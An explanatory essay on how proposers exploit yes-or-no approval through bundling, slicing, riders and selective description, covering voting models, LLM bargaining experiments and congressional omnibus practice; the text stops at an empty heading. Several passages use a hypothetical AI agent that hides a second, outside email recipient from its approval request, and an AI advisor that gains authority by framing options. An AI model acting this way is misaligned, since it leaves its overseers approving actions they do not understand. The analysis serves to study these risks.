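# Bundling, riders and selective description in proposals that need approval

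## What a proposer can do when the approver may only say yes or no

Many decisions require one party to make a proposal and another to accept or refuse it. Legislatures send bills to presidents, school boards put budgets to local voters, and software asks its users for permission before it acts. The approver can block a proposal but usually cannot rewrite it, so the proposer can win consent for things the approver does not want.

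Suppose a legislature passes a budget with a clause that exempts one industry from a safety rule. The president dislikes the clause but can only sign or veto the whole bill, and signs it to keep the government running. Or suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, asks permission to "send the report". The user agrees, but the pending email has a second recipient whom the agent did not mention.

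The *proposer*, such as the legislature or the AI agent, is the party that decides what to propose and how to describe it. The *approver* is the person, group or program that can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot rewrite it. The *default* is what happens after a refusal. It is often the status quo but can be much worse, as when a government runs out of money. A *package* is a set of items that the approver must accept or refuse together, such as the budget with its clause or the email with its two recipients.

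### The agenda-setter model

The standard analysis is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which considers local spending referendums. A school superintendent or a public works department proposes a budget, the residents vote yes or no, and the law fixes the budget that applies if they vote no. Economists had usually assumed that political competition pushes spending towards the level the median voter likes best. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a monopoly on proposals removes that pressure, because voters cannot get the median voter's favorite budget by rejecting other budgets if nobody will propose it.

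The core of the model needs only one approver and a line of possible policies, say levels of spending. The approver has an ideal point *v* and likes a policy less the further it lies from *v* in either direction. If the default is *q*, the approver accepts any proposal *x* that is at least as close to the ideal as the default is:

|*x* − *v*| ≤ |*q* − *v*|

Suppose the approver's ideal level of spending is *v*, and if the approver says no, spending will be *q*, which is lower. The approver will accept any level at least as close to *v* as *q* is, which means anything from *q* to 2*v* − *q*. The proposer knows both numbers, wants more spending than the approver does, and can make only one offer. The proposer's best offer is the acceptable level closest to the proposer's own ideal.

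If the default is at 0, the approver's ideal at 1 and the proposer's ideal at 2 or beyond, the approver will accept anything from 0 to 2, so the proposer offers 2. This is as far from the approver's ideal as the default is, so the approver is indifferent and accepts. Romer and Rosenthal assume a yes in case of a tie and call the assumption arbitrary and unimportant. The approver would prefer an offer of 1.99 to the default. The veto keeps the approver from ending up worse off than under the default, but the proposer gets the whole gain from agreement.

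If the default moves to −3, it lies 4 away from the approver's ideal of 1, so the approver accepts anything up to 5, even though no one's preferences have changed. A proposer who wanted only 2 still offers 2, but one who wants 5 or more can now get 5. For each unit the default moves further from the approver's ideal, a proposer who wants more can get one more unit.

| Default | Offers that an approver with ideal 1 accepts | Outcome if the proposer wants 5 or more |
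|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 to 5 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 to 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 only | 1 |

A must-pass bill is one whose refusal would cause something most approvers want to avoid, such as a government shutdown. Such a bill belongs near the top of this table.

In the original version there are many voters, and the proposer looks for the largest budget that at least half of them will approve. If the default budget matches or exceeds the median voter's ideal, the proposer can do no better than leave it in place. If the default is below that ideal, lowering it further can raise the approved budget and never reduces it. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the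 new bridge should not depend on how bad the old one was, provided a new bridge is worth building at all. When the old bridge is bad enough, every voter in the example would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes.

A large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking, because officials can then no longer threaten them with zero funding. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted proposals, then before Congress, for "zero-base" reviews that would require federal programs to justify their whole budget every few years. If a majority would hate to lose a program, a default of zero strengthens the agency that writes the proposal.

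In Oregon, state law tied each school district's default budget to a 1916 base that grew by 6 percent a year, and in many districts the default came to zero. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. They concluded that the large districts used inadequate defaults, and the implied threat of school closures, to get voters to approve more spending than they wanted. From 1987 to 1990, a state "safety net" held the default at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the use of the default as a threat. A rule change is better evidence than a comparison between districts, which may differ in many other ways, but two of the three researchers were testing their own theory.

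*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts looked more like the budget-maximizing proposer in the model, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted.

The model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the approver will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) drops that assumption, and the proposer can then lose much of his power. A proposer who fears a refusal may do best to offer a menu of options and let the approver choose. If approvers with more demanding ideals are progressively less likely, the best menu contains everything between the default and the proposer's own ideal, and the approver often gets exactly what she wants. If they are progressively more likely, and the proposer's loss is proportional to the distance from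 his ideal, he does best to offer only that ideal.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) finds that repeated offers can help the approver, who can refuse and wait for something better, but do not always do so. The proposer can open with a modest offer that only an approver with a low ideal would take. A refusal then reveals that the approver wants more, and the proposer can credibly insist on a high figure. The proposer may do better still when a group votes on a series of proposals and the policy has many parts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a proposer who can tailor each proposal to the result of the last vote gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial default, even if the voters anticipate this.

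### Why anyone uses a yes-or-no gate

Approvers usually accept being limited to yes or no because the proposer knows more. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, describes the typical approver as someone who lacks the expertise, the time or the formal right to draw up a counterproposal, and adds that a veto is easy to set up. The approver has to specify only one default, whereas a list of permitted decisions would have to cover every case in advance. Justice White made a similar argument in 1983, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's decision to strike down the "legislative veto", which had let Congress block decisions it had delegated to agencies. Without it, he wrote, Congress must either try to write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking over to the agencies.

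Handing over the decision altogether requires a great deal of trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) presents a theorem that a principal (the person who delegates) is willing to delegate every possible decision only if she has *total trust* in the agent, even when the two want the same things. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she comes to expect the same.

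Requiring approval also stops some harm outright. Mylovanov gives the example of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A biased member issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to drive the company out of business, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The society then required opinions to be reviewed and approved by someone who had no part in preparing them.

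Being limited to a yes-or-no answer does not have to leave the approver worse off. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) recounts a proof by Kleinberg and Kleinberg that, in a model of expert search, an approver who announces which proposals are eligible and then judges a single one does as well as with any more elaborate exchange of messages. The result requires the approver to stick to the announced rule.

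### Keeping a veto or delegating fully

The choice between a veto and full delegation, where the proposer simply decides, is closer than it looks. Suppose the approver's ideal decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the proposer knows it. The proposer wants that number plus a bias *b*. Under full delegation the outcome is always *b* too high for the approver, but it reflects everything the proposer knows.

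Suppose the approver has a veto, the bias is 0.05 and the default is 0.40. If the right answer is 0.42, the proposer would like 0.47. An approver who worked out the right answer from that proposal would refuse it, because the default is closer to 0.42. The proposer foresees this and exaggerates. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, work out the most informative equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone). With these numbers, the proposer offers 0.50 when the right answer is between 0.40 and 0.50, and 0.60 when it is between 0.50 and 0.55. The default stands when the right answer is between 0.35 and 0.40, and in all other cases the proposer gets exactly what he wants.

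The average overshoot is still 0.05, so the veto has corrected none of the bias, and it has made the information less precise. If the approver's loss is the square of the error, her expected loss rises from *b*² to *b*² + (4/3)*b*³, a small increase of about 7 percent in this example. Lubensky and Schmidbauer note another, less informative equilibrium in which the approver does exactly as well as under full delegation.

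The best-known result against the veto comes from this setting. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In Mylovanov's restatement for the uniform case, with a default *p*₀, full delegation is strictly better when the bias *b* is at most (1 − *p*₀)/3. Above that threshold, the veto is better for a principal who is not too averse to risk. With a default of 0.40, the threshold is a bias of 0.20, four times the bias in the example.

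Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion under a different condition. A veto is better than delegation, however far apart the parties' preferences are, if it leads the agent to drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to assumptions about how often each kind of case comes up. Even in Dessein's setting, the veto is better if the default is nearly right in most cases. Marino's condition seems the more natural one to consider when deciding whether an AI agent's actions should need approval, since approval is meant to stop the occasional bad action.

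Both results take the default as given. In Mylovanov's 2008 article, the approver may choose the default, and a veto can then achieve the best outcome open to her under any arrangement without payments. In the uniform example, she sets the default at 1 − *b*. The proposer gets his way up to that point, and she refuses anything higher. The result requires that the proposer not want more than the approver when she wants little and less than her when she wants much. She must also give up nearly all other control over the decision, because an approver free to pick among several fallbacks would overrule the proposer too often. Even then, the good equilibrium is usually one of several, and the rules don't guarantee that the parties will settle on it.

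Some proposers, like a financial adviser paid by commission, want the same thing whatever the facts. Hu and Lei (2025), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that even then an approver with a veto can get useful information from the proposer if she commits to a rule in advance. In their example, an adviser knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy is suitable, and the two are equally likely. The suitable policy is worth 1 to the approver, the unsuitable one −3, and doing nothing 0. The adviser values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and inaction at 0. If the approver always accepts the mild policy and accepts the aggressive policy half the time, the adviser expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to mislead. The approver then expects 0.75, compared with 0 if she had no advice. However, she rejects half of the aggressive proposals even though all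 of them are suitable.

### What goes into the package and what the proposer says about it

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know exactly which budget they are voting on. This does not help them, because the proposer's advantage comes from choosing what goes into the proposal. A president may likewise read every word of an unwanted clause and still sign the budget that contains it.

A proposer can also change what the approver believes by describing the proposal selectively. Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply their model to a doctor who earns more by treating more and a patient who can refuse treatment. The doctor misdiagnoses to prevent a refusal, and the distorted diagnosis can harm the patient more than the extra treatment does. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system that advises managers can acquire real authority by picking the options and framing the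 trade-offs, even though the managers keep the formal sign-off.

The email combines bundling with selective description. It includes a second recipient, and even a fully informed user could only approve or reject the whole email. The approval request doesn't mention that recipient, so the user doesn't know there is anything to object to.

*Selective description* differs from lying and from framing. Suppose a pending email would send a report to a colleague, Dana, and to an address at another company. The request "send the report to Dana" is selective description because every word is true, but it omits a fact that might have led the approver to refuse. A request that called Dana the only recipient would be a lie. *Framing* changes how the approver judges a proposal without changing its content. "Share the report with Dana and a partner company" and "disclose the report to Dana and an outside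 company" both name both recipients, but the second may well be refused more often. Anyone who compares the request with the pending email can see that the lie contradicts it and that the selective description leaves out a recipient. The comparison helps much less against framing, because the request names every recipient and influences the approver only through its choice of words.

The boundary of selective description is unclear because every summary leaves things out. An omission matters if the missing fact might have changed the approver's answer, which depends on the approver. Suppose an agent asks to send an email without mentioning a second recipient at another company. A user who copies that company on everything would have said yes anyway. Leaving out the attachment's size would rarely matter to anyone. The agent's motive is irrelevant, because the approval is equally uninformed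 whether the agent left out the recipient to hide it or to keep the request short.

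## How a package carries items that would fail alone

Suppose one approver faces two items and knows exactly what each is worth to her. Compared with the default, item A is worth +5 and item B is worth −3. If the proposer offers them separately, she accepts A, refuses B and ends up with 5. If he offers them only as a package, she must choose between 2 for both and 0 for neither. She accepts the package, so B passes and she ends up with 2 instead of 5.

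The example assumes *separable preferences*, under which the value of one item does not depend on whether another passes. A package is then worth the sum of its items, and the approver accepts it if that sum does not fall below *d*, the value of the default:

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ ≥ *d*

The condition sets no limit on how bad any single item may be. With a default of 0, item A can carry any collection of unwanted items that makes the approver worse off by no more than 5 in total. If a refusal would itself make her worse off by 4, the limit rises to 9.

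She knows exactly how much she loses from B, but she cannot act on that knowledge unless she can refuse B alone. She could threaten to reject the whole package unless the proposer drops B, but he has little reason to believe her, since rejecting it would leave her 2 worse off.

Suppose the proposer also wants item C, which would make the approver worse off by 8, and can propose any fraction of it. If B and C are equally valuable to him, he includes all of B, because it harms her less, and then adds a quarter of C. Her total is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, which leaves her indifferent. As in Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the proposer takes the whole gain but cannot leave her worse off than the default. When a group must approve the proposal, he can leave the group worse off than the default.

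### Three majorities for a program that everyone opposes

In *Slicing and Bundling*, Câmara and Eguia (2017) study a legislature in which one proposer writes all the bills and the other members vote on them. The proposer can combine policies in one bill, but can also split a policy into parts and spread them over several bills. In their first example, three voters decide by simple majority, and the proposer wants to pass an education policy, a gun control policy and a tax policy. Each policy is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to the other two.

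| | Education | Gun control | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Voter 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Voter 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

In separate votes, every policy loses 2–1. A bill that combines education and gun control passes 2–1, because voters 1 and 2 each gain 1 from it, while voter 3 loses 4. The tax policy must then be voted on alone, and it fails. A single bill with all three policies would leave each voter worse off by 1, so all of them would reject it. The proposer can therefore pass at most two of the three policies without splitting them.

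By cutting each policy in half and pairing the halves, the proposer can pass everything:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes 2–1, and every voter ends up at 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. In three majority votes, the legislature has enacted a program it would have rejected unanimously as one bill. No voter made a mistake or lacked information. Voter 1 gains 0.5 from each of the first two bills, and opposing them would not stop the third, which passes with the votes of the other two voters.

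The example assumes that half a policy is worth half as much to everyone, which fits spending better than it fits rules. Câmara and Eguia's illustration is NASA's space exploration program, which a proposer could divide into missions to Mars, Jupiter and the Moon. A ban seems harder to divide, although they expect their main results to hold under some limits on how policies can be divided.

Suppose the whole program cannot pass as one bill but some part of it can. Under simple majority rule, the bills that pass will then leave a majority of voters no better off than under the default, whatever the exact numbers. If a majority came out ahead, the proposer could add more unwanted policy to the bills until the gain was gone. The proposer never needs more bills than there are policies in the program.

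### Packages of facts

Câmara and Eguia prove that the proposer's problem is mathematically identical to a persuasion problem in which a politician wants voters to approve one proposal of uncertain value. This meant they did not have to solve the proposer's problem from scratch.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and three equally likely states of the world, *a*, *b* and *c*. In each state the proposal is worth 1.1 to a different voter and −1 to the other two. With no further information, all three expect to lose and vote no. If they learned the true state, two of the three would still vote no. But the politician can order a test that rules out just one of the two false states. When the test rules out *c*, the voters who would gain in *a* and in *b* each face an even chance of +1.1 or −1, so both expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. Ruling out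 *a* or *b* wins over a different pair. The proposal therefore always passes, even though each voter expects to lose 0.3 from it before the test.

In the legislative example, each state corresponds to a policy and each test result to a bill. If the true state is *a*, the test rules out *b* half the time and *c* half the time, just as the proposer put half of the education policy in one bill and half in another. A voter weighs gains and losses by the size of each policy's portion when judging a bill and by probability when judging a test result, but the sums are the same.

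With a single voter, the politician designs a test that groups bad states with good ones, adding the least harmful bad states first, until the voter gains nothing by saying yes. The same rule put all of B into the package before any of C. In this model, the politician doesn't lie or hide anything. The voters know how the test works and draw the right conclusions from it, which readers of a selective description often cannot do.

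### One large bill or several small ones

Slicing works because each bill can appeal to a different majority, so a limit on the number of bills can protect the voters. Câmara and Eguia prove that limiting the proposer to one bill leaves every voter at least as well off as any higher limit would. They assume that all voters rank the policies in the same order and agree on which are better than nothing. Voters may disagree about how much better or worse each policy is.

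Câmara and Eguia give an example with two voters, in which a bill passes with one yes vote. Education is worth 2 to each voter, gun control is worth −1 to voter 1 and −3 to voter 2, and the tax policy is worth −6 to voter 1 and −5 to voter 2. The proposer values all three policies equally. With no limit on the number of bills, she writes one for each voter. The first combines half of education with all of gun control, which is worth 0 to voter 1. The second combines half of education with a fifth of the tax policy, which is worth 0 to voter 2. Each voter accepts the bill written for him, since Câmara and Eguia also count indifference as a yes, but the other bill passes too and leaves him worse off.

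The same numbers show what other rules would do:

| Rule | What the proposer passes | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough, any number of bills | Education, gun control, 1/5 of taxes | −0.2 | −2 |
| One yes is enough, one bill only | Education, gun control, 1/6 of taxes | 0 | −1.83 |
| Both must say yes | Education, 2/3 of gun control | 1.33 | 0 |

The one-bill limit helps both voters here a little, but unanimity helps them much more. Câmara and Eguia prove that, under the same assumption about rankings, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any other voting rule.

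Without that assumption, the limit can hurt somebody. In the first example, the three voters rank the policies differently. If the proposer could offer only one bill, her best choice would be two whole policies and half of the third. Two voters would end up at 0 and the third at −2.5, whereas slicing would leave all three at −1.

Câmara and Eguia present the limit as theoretical support for omnibus bills, which join many measures, often unrelated, under a single vote. The harm in their model comes from letting the proposer choose the pieces, not from separate decisions themselves. In the three-voter example, all three policies would have failed if a rule had required a separate vote on each whole policy.

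### How much a bundler could get past real voters

Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, tried to measure how often a proposer could find such a package, which a few constructed examples cannot show. In their model, each voter values each issue at either +1 or −1, and issues cannot be divided. Voters approve a bundle if they like more than half of the issues in it. The proposer has no vote but decides which issues go together, and wants the minority to prevail on every issue.

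Their smallest example has five voters and three issues. Four voters want the first issue, but only two want the second and only two want the third. Three voters want at least two of the issues, so the bundle passes 3–2, including two issues that a majority opposes.

A bundle can pass unanimously even if most of its issues would fail in separate votes. Suppose 21 voters all approve a bundle of 15 issues because each voter likes 8 of them. That makes 168 favorable opinions. Thirteen of the issues could have 10 supporters each, one short of a majority, so they would fail on their own. The other two issues would have the remaining 38 favorable opinions, 21 for one and 17 for the other.

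Bundling can also cause popular items to fail. In another example with seven voters and nine issues, seven of the issues have majority support, but each voter likes only four of the nine, so all seven vote against the bundle. Separating the popular issues from the unpopular ones doesn't always prevent this. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters in which a bundle of 11 issues with majority support gets two votes, while a bundle of 10 issues without majority support gets ten.

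Accidental bundles are mostly harmless. When voters' opinions and the contents of bundles are both random, voting on a bundle leaves the group slightly better off on average. With *n* voters and *m* issues, the expected benefit is about 2/(π√(*nm*)) on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.006 for 101 voters and 101 issues. Splitting the bundle at random into *k* parts multiplies the expected benefit by √*k*.

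A proposer who knows every voter's opinion can reverse far more majorities. Jones and colleagues generated random groups of voters with 13 issues and checked every way to divide the issues into bundles of odd size. For almost every group, some division reversed the majority on more than two thirds of the issues. In the worst case, a division reversed the majority on 12 of the 13.

They then used answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey on 11 issues, including immigration levels, a ban on assault-style weapons and a universal basic income. They formed 1,000 imaginary committees from the respondents, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. In every committee, the right bundles would have defeated the majority on more than half of the issues, usually 7 or 8 of the 11 and at most 10.

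These counts include popular items that the proposer blocks as well as unpopular ones that pass, so they overstate how many unwanted items a package could carry into law. The record case consists only of blocking. In *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (Jones and Christakis, 2025), a committee agrees with 10 of 11 proposals but votes down all of them because they arrive in three badly matched bills. A proposer who dislikes a popular measure can often just keep it off the agenda instead.

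The committee members also probably had firmer and more divided opinions than the public. Jones and colleagues dropped everyone who gave a neutral answer on any of the 11 issues, which removed about nine in ten respondents, and left out the four issues with the most agreement.

The model assumes equal stakes, which probably understates what a proposer can get approved by bundling. Jones and Christakis explain in their essay that a bundler can exploit voters who care deeply about one issue, but the model has no such voters. Item A could carry item B only because the approver cared more about A. Unequal stakes would also let voters trade votes, though, sometimes to everyone's benefit.

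Jones and Christakis conclude that legislatures should put separate issues in separate bills, whereas Câmara and Eguia find a case for one large bill. The two recommendations are compatible because voters do better with one bill than with several that the proposer has designed to divide them, and they can do better still if the proposer has no say in how issues are grouped.

### Winning a sequence of votes

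A proposer who can return with new proposals has another way to use disagreement among voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the published version of their 2022 paper, study a fixed number of rounds in which the same person makes every proposal. In each round, voters choose between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. Only the winner of the last round takes effect. The proposer can respond to each result but cannot commit to future proposals, and the voters foresee what she will do.

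The following rankings produce the simplest of their examples. There are four policies, and the initial default is *z*.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

Every voter prefers the default *z* to the proposer's favorite, *w*. With three rounds, the proposer gets *w* anyway.

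In the last round, the proposer will offer the policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current default. If the default is *z*, she offers *y*, and voters 2 and 3 accept. If it is *y*, she offers *x*, and voters 1 and 2 accept. If it is *x*, she offers *w*, and voters 1 and 3 accept.

With two rounds left and *z* as the default, she proposes *y*. The voters know that refusing will lead to *y* in the last round and accepting will lead to *x*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *x*, so they accept. By the same reasoning, a default of *y* with two rounds left ends in *w*.

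In the first of three rounds, she again proposes *y*. Now refusing it leads to *x* and accepting it leads to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y*, then approve *x* and finally *w*. Voter 1 would much rather keep *z*, but he votes for *y*, his last choice, because he knows that *z* would not survive the later rounds.

Voters had more protection in older models of agenda control. If voters never look ahead, the proposer can lead them from *z* to *w* by the same route. But if they look ahead and she has to announce all her proposals in advance, the best she can get is *x*. If she can adapt her proposals as she goes, she can get *w* even when voters look ahead.

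The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*: for every policy other than the proposer's favorite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If this condition holds and there are enough rounds, she gets her favorite from any starting point. If it fails, she cannot get her favorite from some starting points. For example, if a majority in the example above preferred *x* to *w*, no policy would be better than *x* for both the proposer and a majority, so she would get stuck at *x* however many rounds she had.

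When all policies lie on a line, manipulability usually fails, because once a policy is between the proposer's ideal and the median voter's, a majority will reject any move closer to the proposer's ideal. With two issues, it fails if the proposer's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span. With three or more, it almost always holds, at least if everyone judges a policy by its distance from their ideal. This is because, from any policy, some small changes please a majority and leave the proposer almost exactly as well off, unless the voters' ideals line up in a special way. The proposer can then adjust such a change slightly toward her own ideal and benefit without losing the majority.

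This gives a proposer a reason to bundle besides getting an unpopular item passed. If the legislature is debating one or two issues, she can gain by adding a third, even if the default on that issue is already her favorite outcome. Money has the same effect, because any decision becomes manipulable if she can also redistribute benefits among the voters. Three rounds are then enough under any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority. Her power comes from the possibility of payments, so nobody needs to receive one in the end.

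She also needs a deadline. If the voters can reconsider forever, the best outcome she can reach from *z* in the example is *y*. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, but everyone knows she would go on from *x* to *w*. Voters 2 and 3 like *w* less than *y*, so they refuse to move to *x*.

None of this can happen to a single approver with consistent preferences, because she can keep the current default at every step.

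### Amendments, counter-proposals and pacts

All these results assume that the proposer alone controls what comes to a vote. A right to amend would solve the problem for the single approver, because she could strike item B from the package and keep A, which is worth 5 to her. A right to make a counter-proposal would help if the proposer also wants A, because she could make him choose between A alone and nothing.

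When a group votes, a right to amend may not change the outcome. The first of the three half-and-half bills, for example, combines education with gun control. Voters 2 and 3 dislike the education half and together could strike it. But voter 2 can see that the rest of the bill would then fail, because voters 1 and 3 oppose gun control. He would lose his gain of 0.5, so he joins voter 1 in voting to keep the package intact.

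Letting other people propose can make more of a difference. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) analyzes a procedure that draws a new proposer at random in each round. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 0.5 and the first proposer's is 0.7. If 0.7 wins the first vote, the next proposer can win with anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so the first proposer may end up with 0.3. If she proposes 0.5 instead, no later proposal can beat it. This is her best choice unless her ideal is extreme. When the average of the voters' ideals is close enough to the median, the procedure can reach the median policy from any default in two rounds.

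That is encouraging, but a package of several issues can't be placed on a single line, and on a line even a sole proposer has limited power. Random turns help less when there is a fixed sum to divide. In Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, which Câmara and Eguia cite, the first proposer still gets a little more than half.

Approvers can often ask for a different proposal without having any right to put it to a vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) tested whether such requests help when the language model Qwen3-Next-80B plays every part. In each of 60 games, one of three representatives named the plan it wanted, and another made the only offer, which needed approval from all three. Each was instructed to do the best for its own group. The first representative always asked for a plan that would have benefited every group. The proposer offered such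 a plan in only 6 games, and the representative whose group stood to lose vetoed the other 54 offers. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number of offers that would have benefited every group rose to 31.

In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer, who represented the first group, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The veto saved the second group nine points, but its representative could not bring the better plan to a vote. The game illustrates the difference between requesting a plan and having the right to propose one, though the experiment is weak evidence about proposers in general because it used one model and menus of only four plans.

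The voters' remaining defense is to agree to reject every bill. If the three voters in Câmara and Eguia's first example did this, each would get 0 instead of −1. But when the last bill comes up, voters 2 and 3 can gain 0.5 each by passing it, and there is no later vote in which voter 1 could punish them. Voter 1 foresees that he will lose 2 on the last bill whatever he does, so he has no reason to turn down 0.5 on the second. The same reasoning breaks the agreement on the first bill. Câmara and Eguia make the same point about their two-voter example, where both voters would like to collude but are tempted to cheat.

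A binding agreement between just two voters would work. If voters 1 and 2 could commit to passing the first bill and blocking the others, they would each end up with 0.5. Voter 3 would end up with −2, which is worse than the −1 he would get under the proposer's full program. A disciplined party might be able to enforce such a pact. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken the proposer in their model.

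Unanimity gives every voter a veto and removes the need for a pact, but it can also block good proposals. In an earlier set of games, Fuad Ali had GPT-4.1 play all the parts in 12 conflicts under both rules, with two final offers per conflict. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, each at some group's expense. Under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited everyone. In the other 22 cases all three groups got the fallback, although every menu included a plan that would have made all of them better off.

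## Riders and omnibus bills in legislatures

A *rider* is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, usually because the provision would fail on its own. Riders are easy to add in the US Congress because, unlike most state legislatures, it has no general rule limiting a bill to one subject.

### How a rider gets into a bill

The sponsor of a rider first looks for a bill that will pass whatever else it contains. Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, interviewed eight congressional aides and two current or former members about this search. One aide, who handled public lands, did not care whether the bill concerned spending: "I just need something that's a must pass." Annual spending bills qualify, and attaching a rider to one puts pressure on members who dislike the rider, because they can refuse it only by risking a shutdown.

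The sponsor, or a party leader acting for the sponsor, then puts the rider into the text, often shortly before the vote, which exploits legislators' lack of time to read it. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) recounts that senators could first see the 1998 omnibus budget bill the day before the final vote, when it lay in pieces around a cloakroom. Asked what was in it, Senator Robert Byrd answered, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Sometimes provisions were added after both chambers had voted. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman 2006) describes how conference committees, the joint panels that reconcile House and Senate versions of a bill, increasingly added provisions that neither chamber had passed. Congress almost always enacted the resulting bills.

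Adding a rider late helps it escape notice, but isn't essential. Krutz found that members concentrate on the main part of an omnibus bill and seldom know the details of the rest. A clause can therefore go unnoticed for weeks in a published text.

The next step is to protect the rider from members who notice it. For each major bill, the House Rules Committee proposes a special rule that sets the length of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. A *closed rule* allows no amendments from the floor. It can also declare the leaders' last changes adopted without a separate vote. A deadline discourages amendments too, because a bill that one chamber changes must go back to the other.

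The bill then needs only a single vote on everything and the president's signature, and the default matters again at this stage. In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and promised to veto any bill that renewed it. Congressional leaders put a multi-year renewal into an omnibus bill that also contained measures he favored, and he signed it. Lack of time played no role in this case, which Krutz describes.

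### How much of Congress's work travels this way

Members can call any bill "omnibus" to make it sound important, so counting omnibus bills requires a definition. Krutz counted a major bill as omnibus if it covered at least three of 19 broad policy areas, or at least ten of 224 narrower ones, and was more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. By this test, 242 of the 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994 were omnibus, and Congress enacted over 98 percent of them. The first modern one, in 1950, combined the government's spending bills. Krutz roughly measured a major bill's importance by the space it received in the yearbook *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*. Omnibus bills took up about 15 percent of that space before 1981 and 39 percent from 1981 to 1994.

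He also followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to omnibus bills. Of these, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest. These percentages imply that about two in five of the bills that became law passed as part of an omnibus bill.

The gap between 98 and 28 percent does not measure how much attachment helped, because leaders choose what to attach, and some of the bills they chose would have passed anyway. Not all 511 attachments were riders in the strict sense. Health care supplied the most (66), followed by defense (54), while civil rights supplied only two. Krutz attributes health care's lead partly to the 22 committees that had a claim to some part of it, since putting a health measure into a larger bill avoided a fight among them.

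An airport program that expired in 1980 shows how hard it is to separate convenience from evasion. Reviving it in a separate bill would have required nine committees to cooperate, and members disagreed about where the program should go. In 1982, two Senate leaders attached it to a tax bill. A House subcommittee chairman who approved of the maneuver said it had spared them contentious amendments.

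Congress now usually passes its regular spending bills as a package. It last enacted all of them individually for fiscal year 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations*, all but two of the regular spending bills enacted for fiscal years 2012 to 2024 were part of omnibus measures. In seven of the years up to 2023, a single law contained all the full-year funding (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

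Reynolds and Hanson found 235 components unrelated to annual spending in the omnibus spending acts of 2007 to 2016. For 94 percent of these, a member of Congress had already introduced a similar bill, but those earlier bills had usually gone through fewer hearings and committee votes than the important laws of the same years. The study left out policy riders in the strict sense, which other researchers had already covered, so it offers little evidence about the most contested additions.

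### The case for omnibus bills

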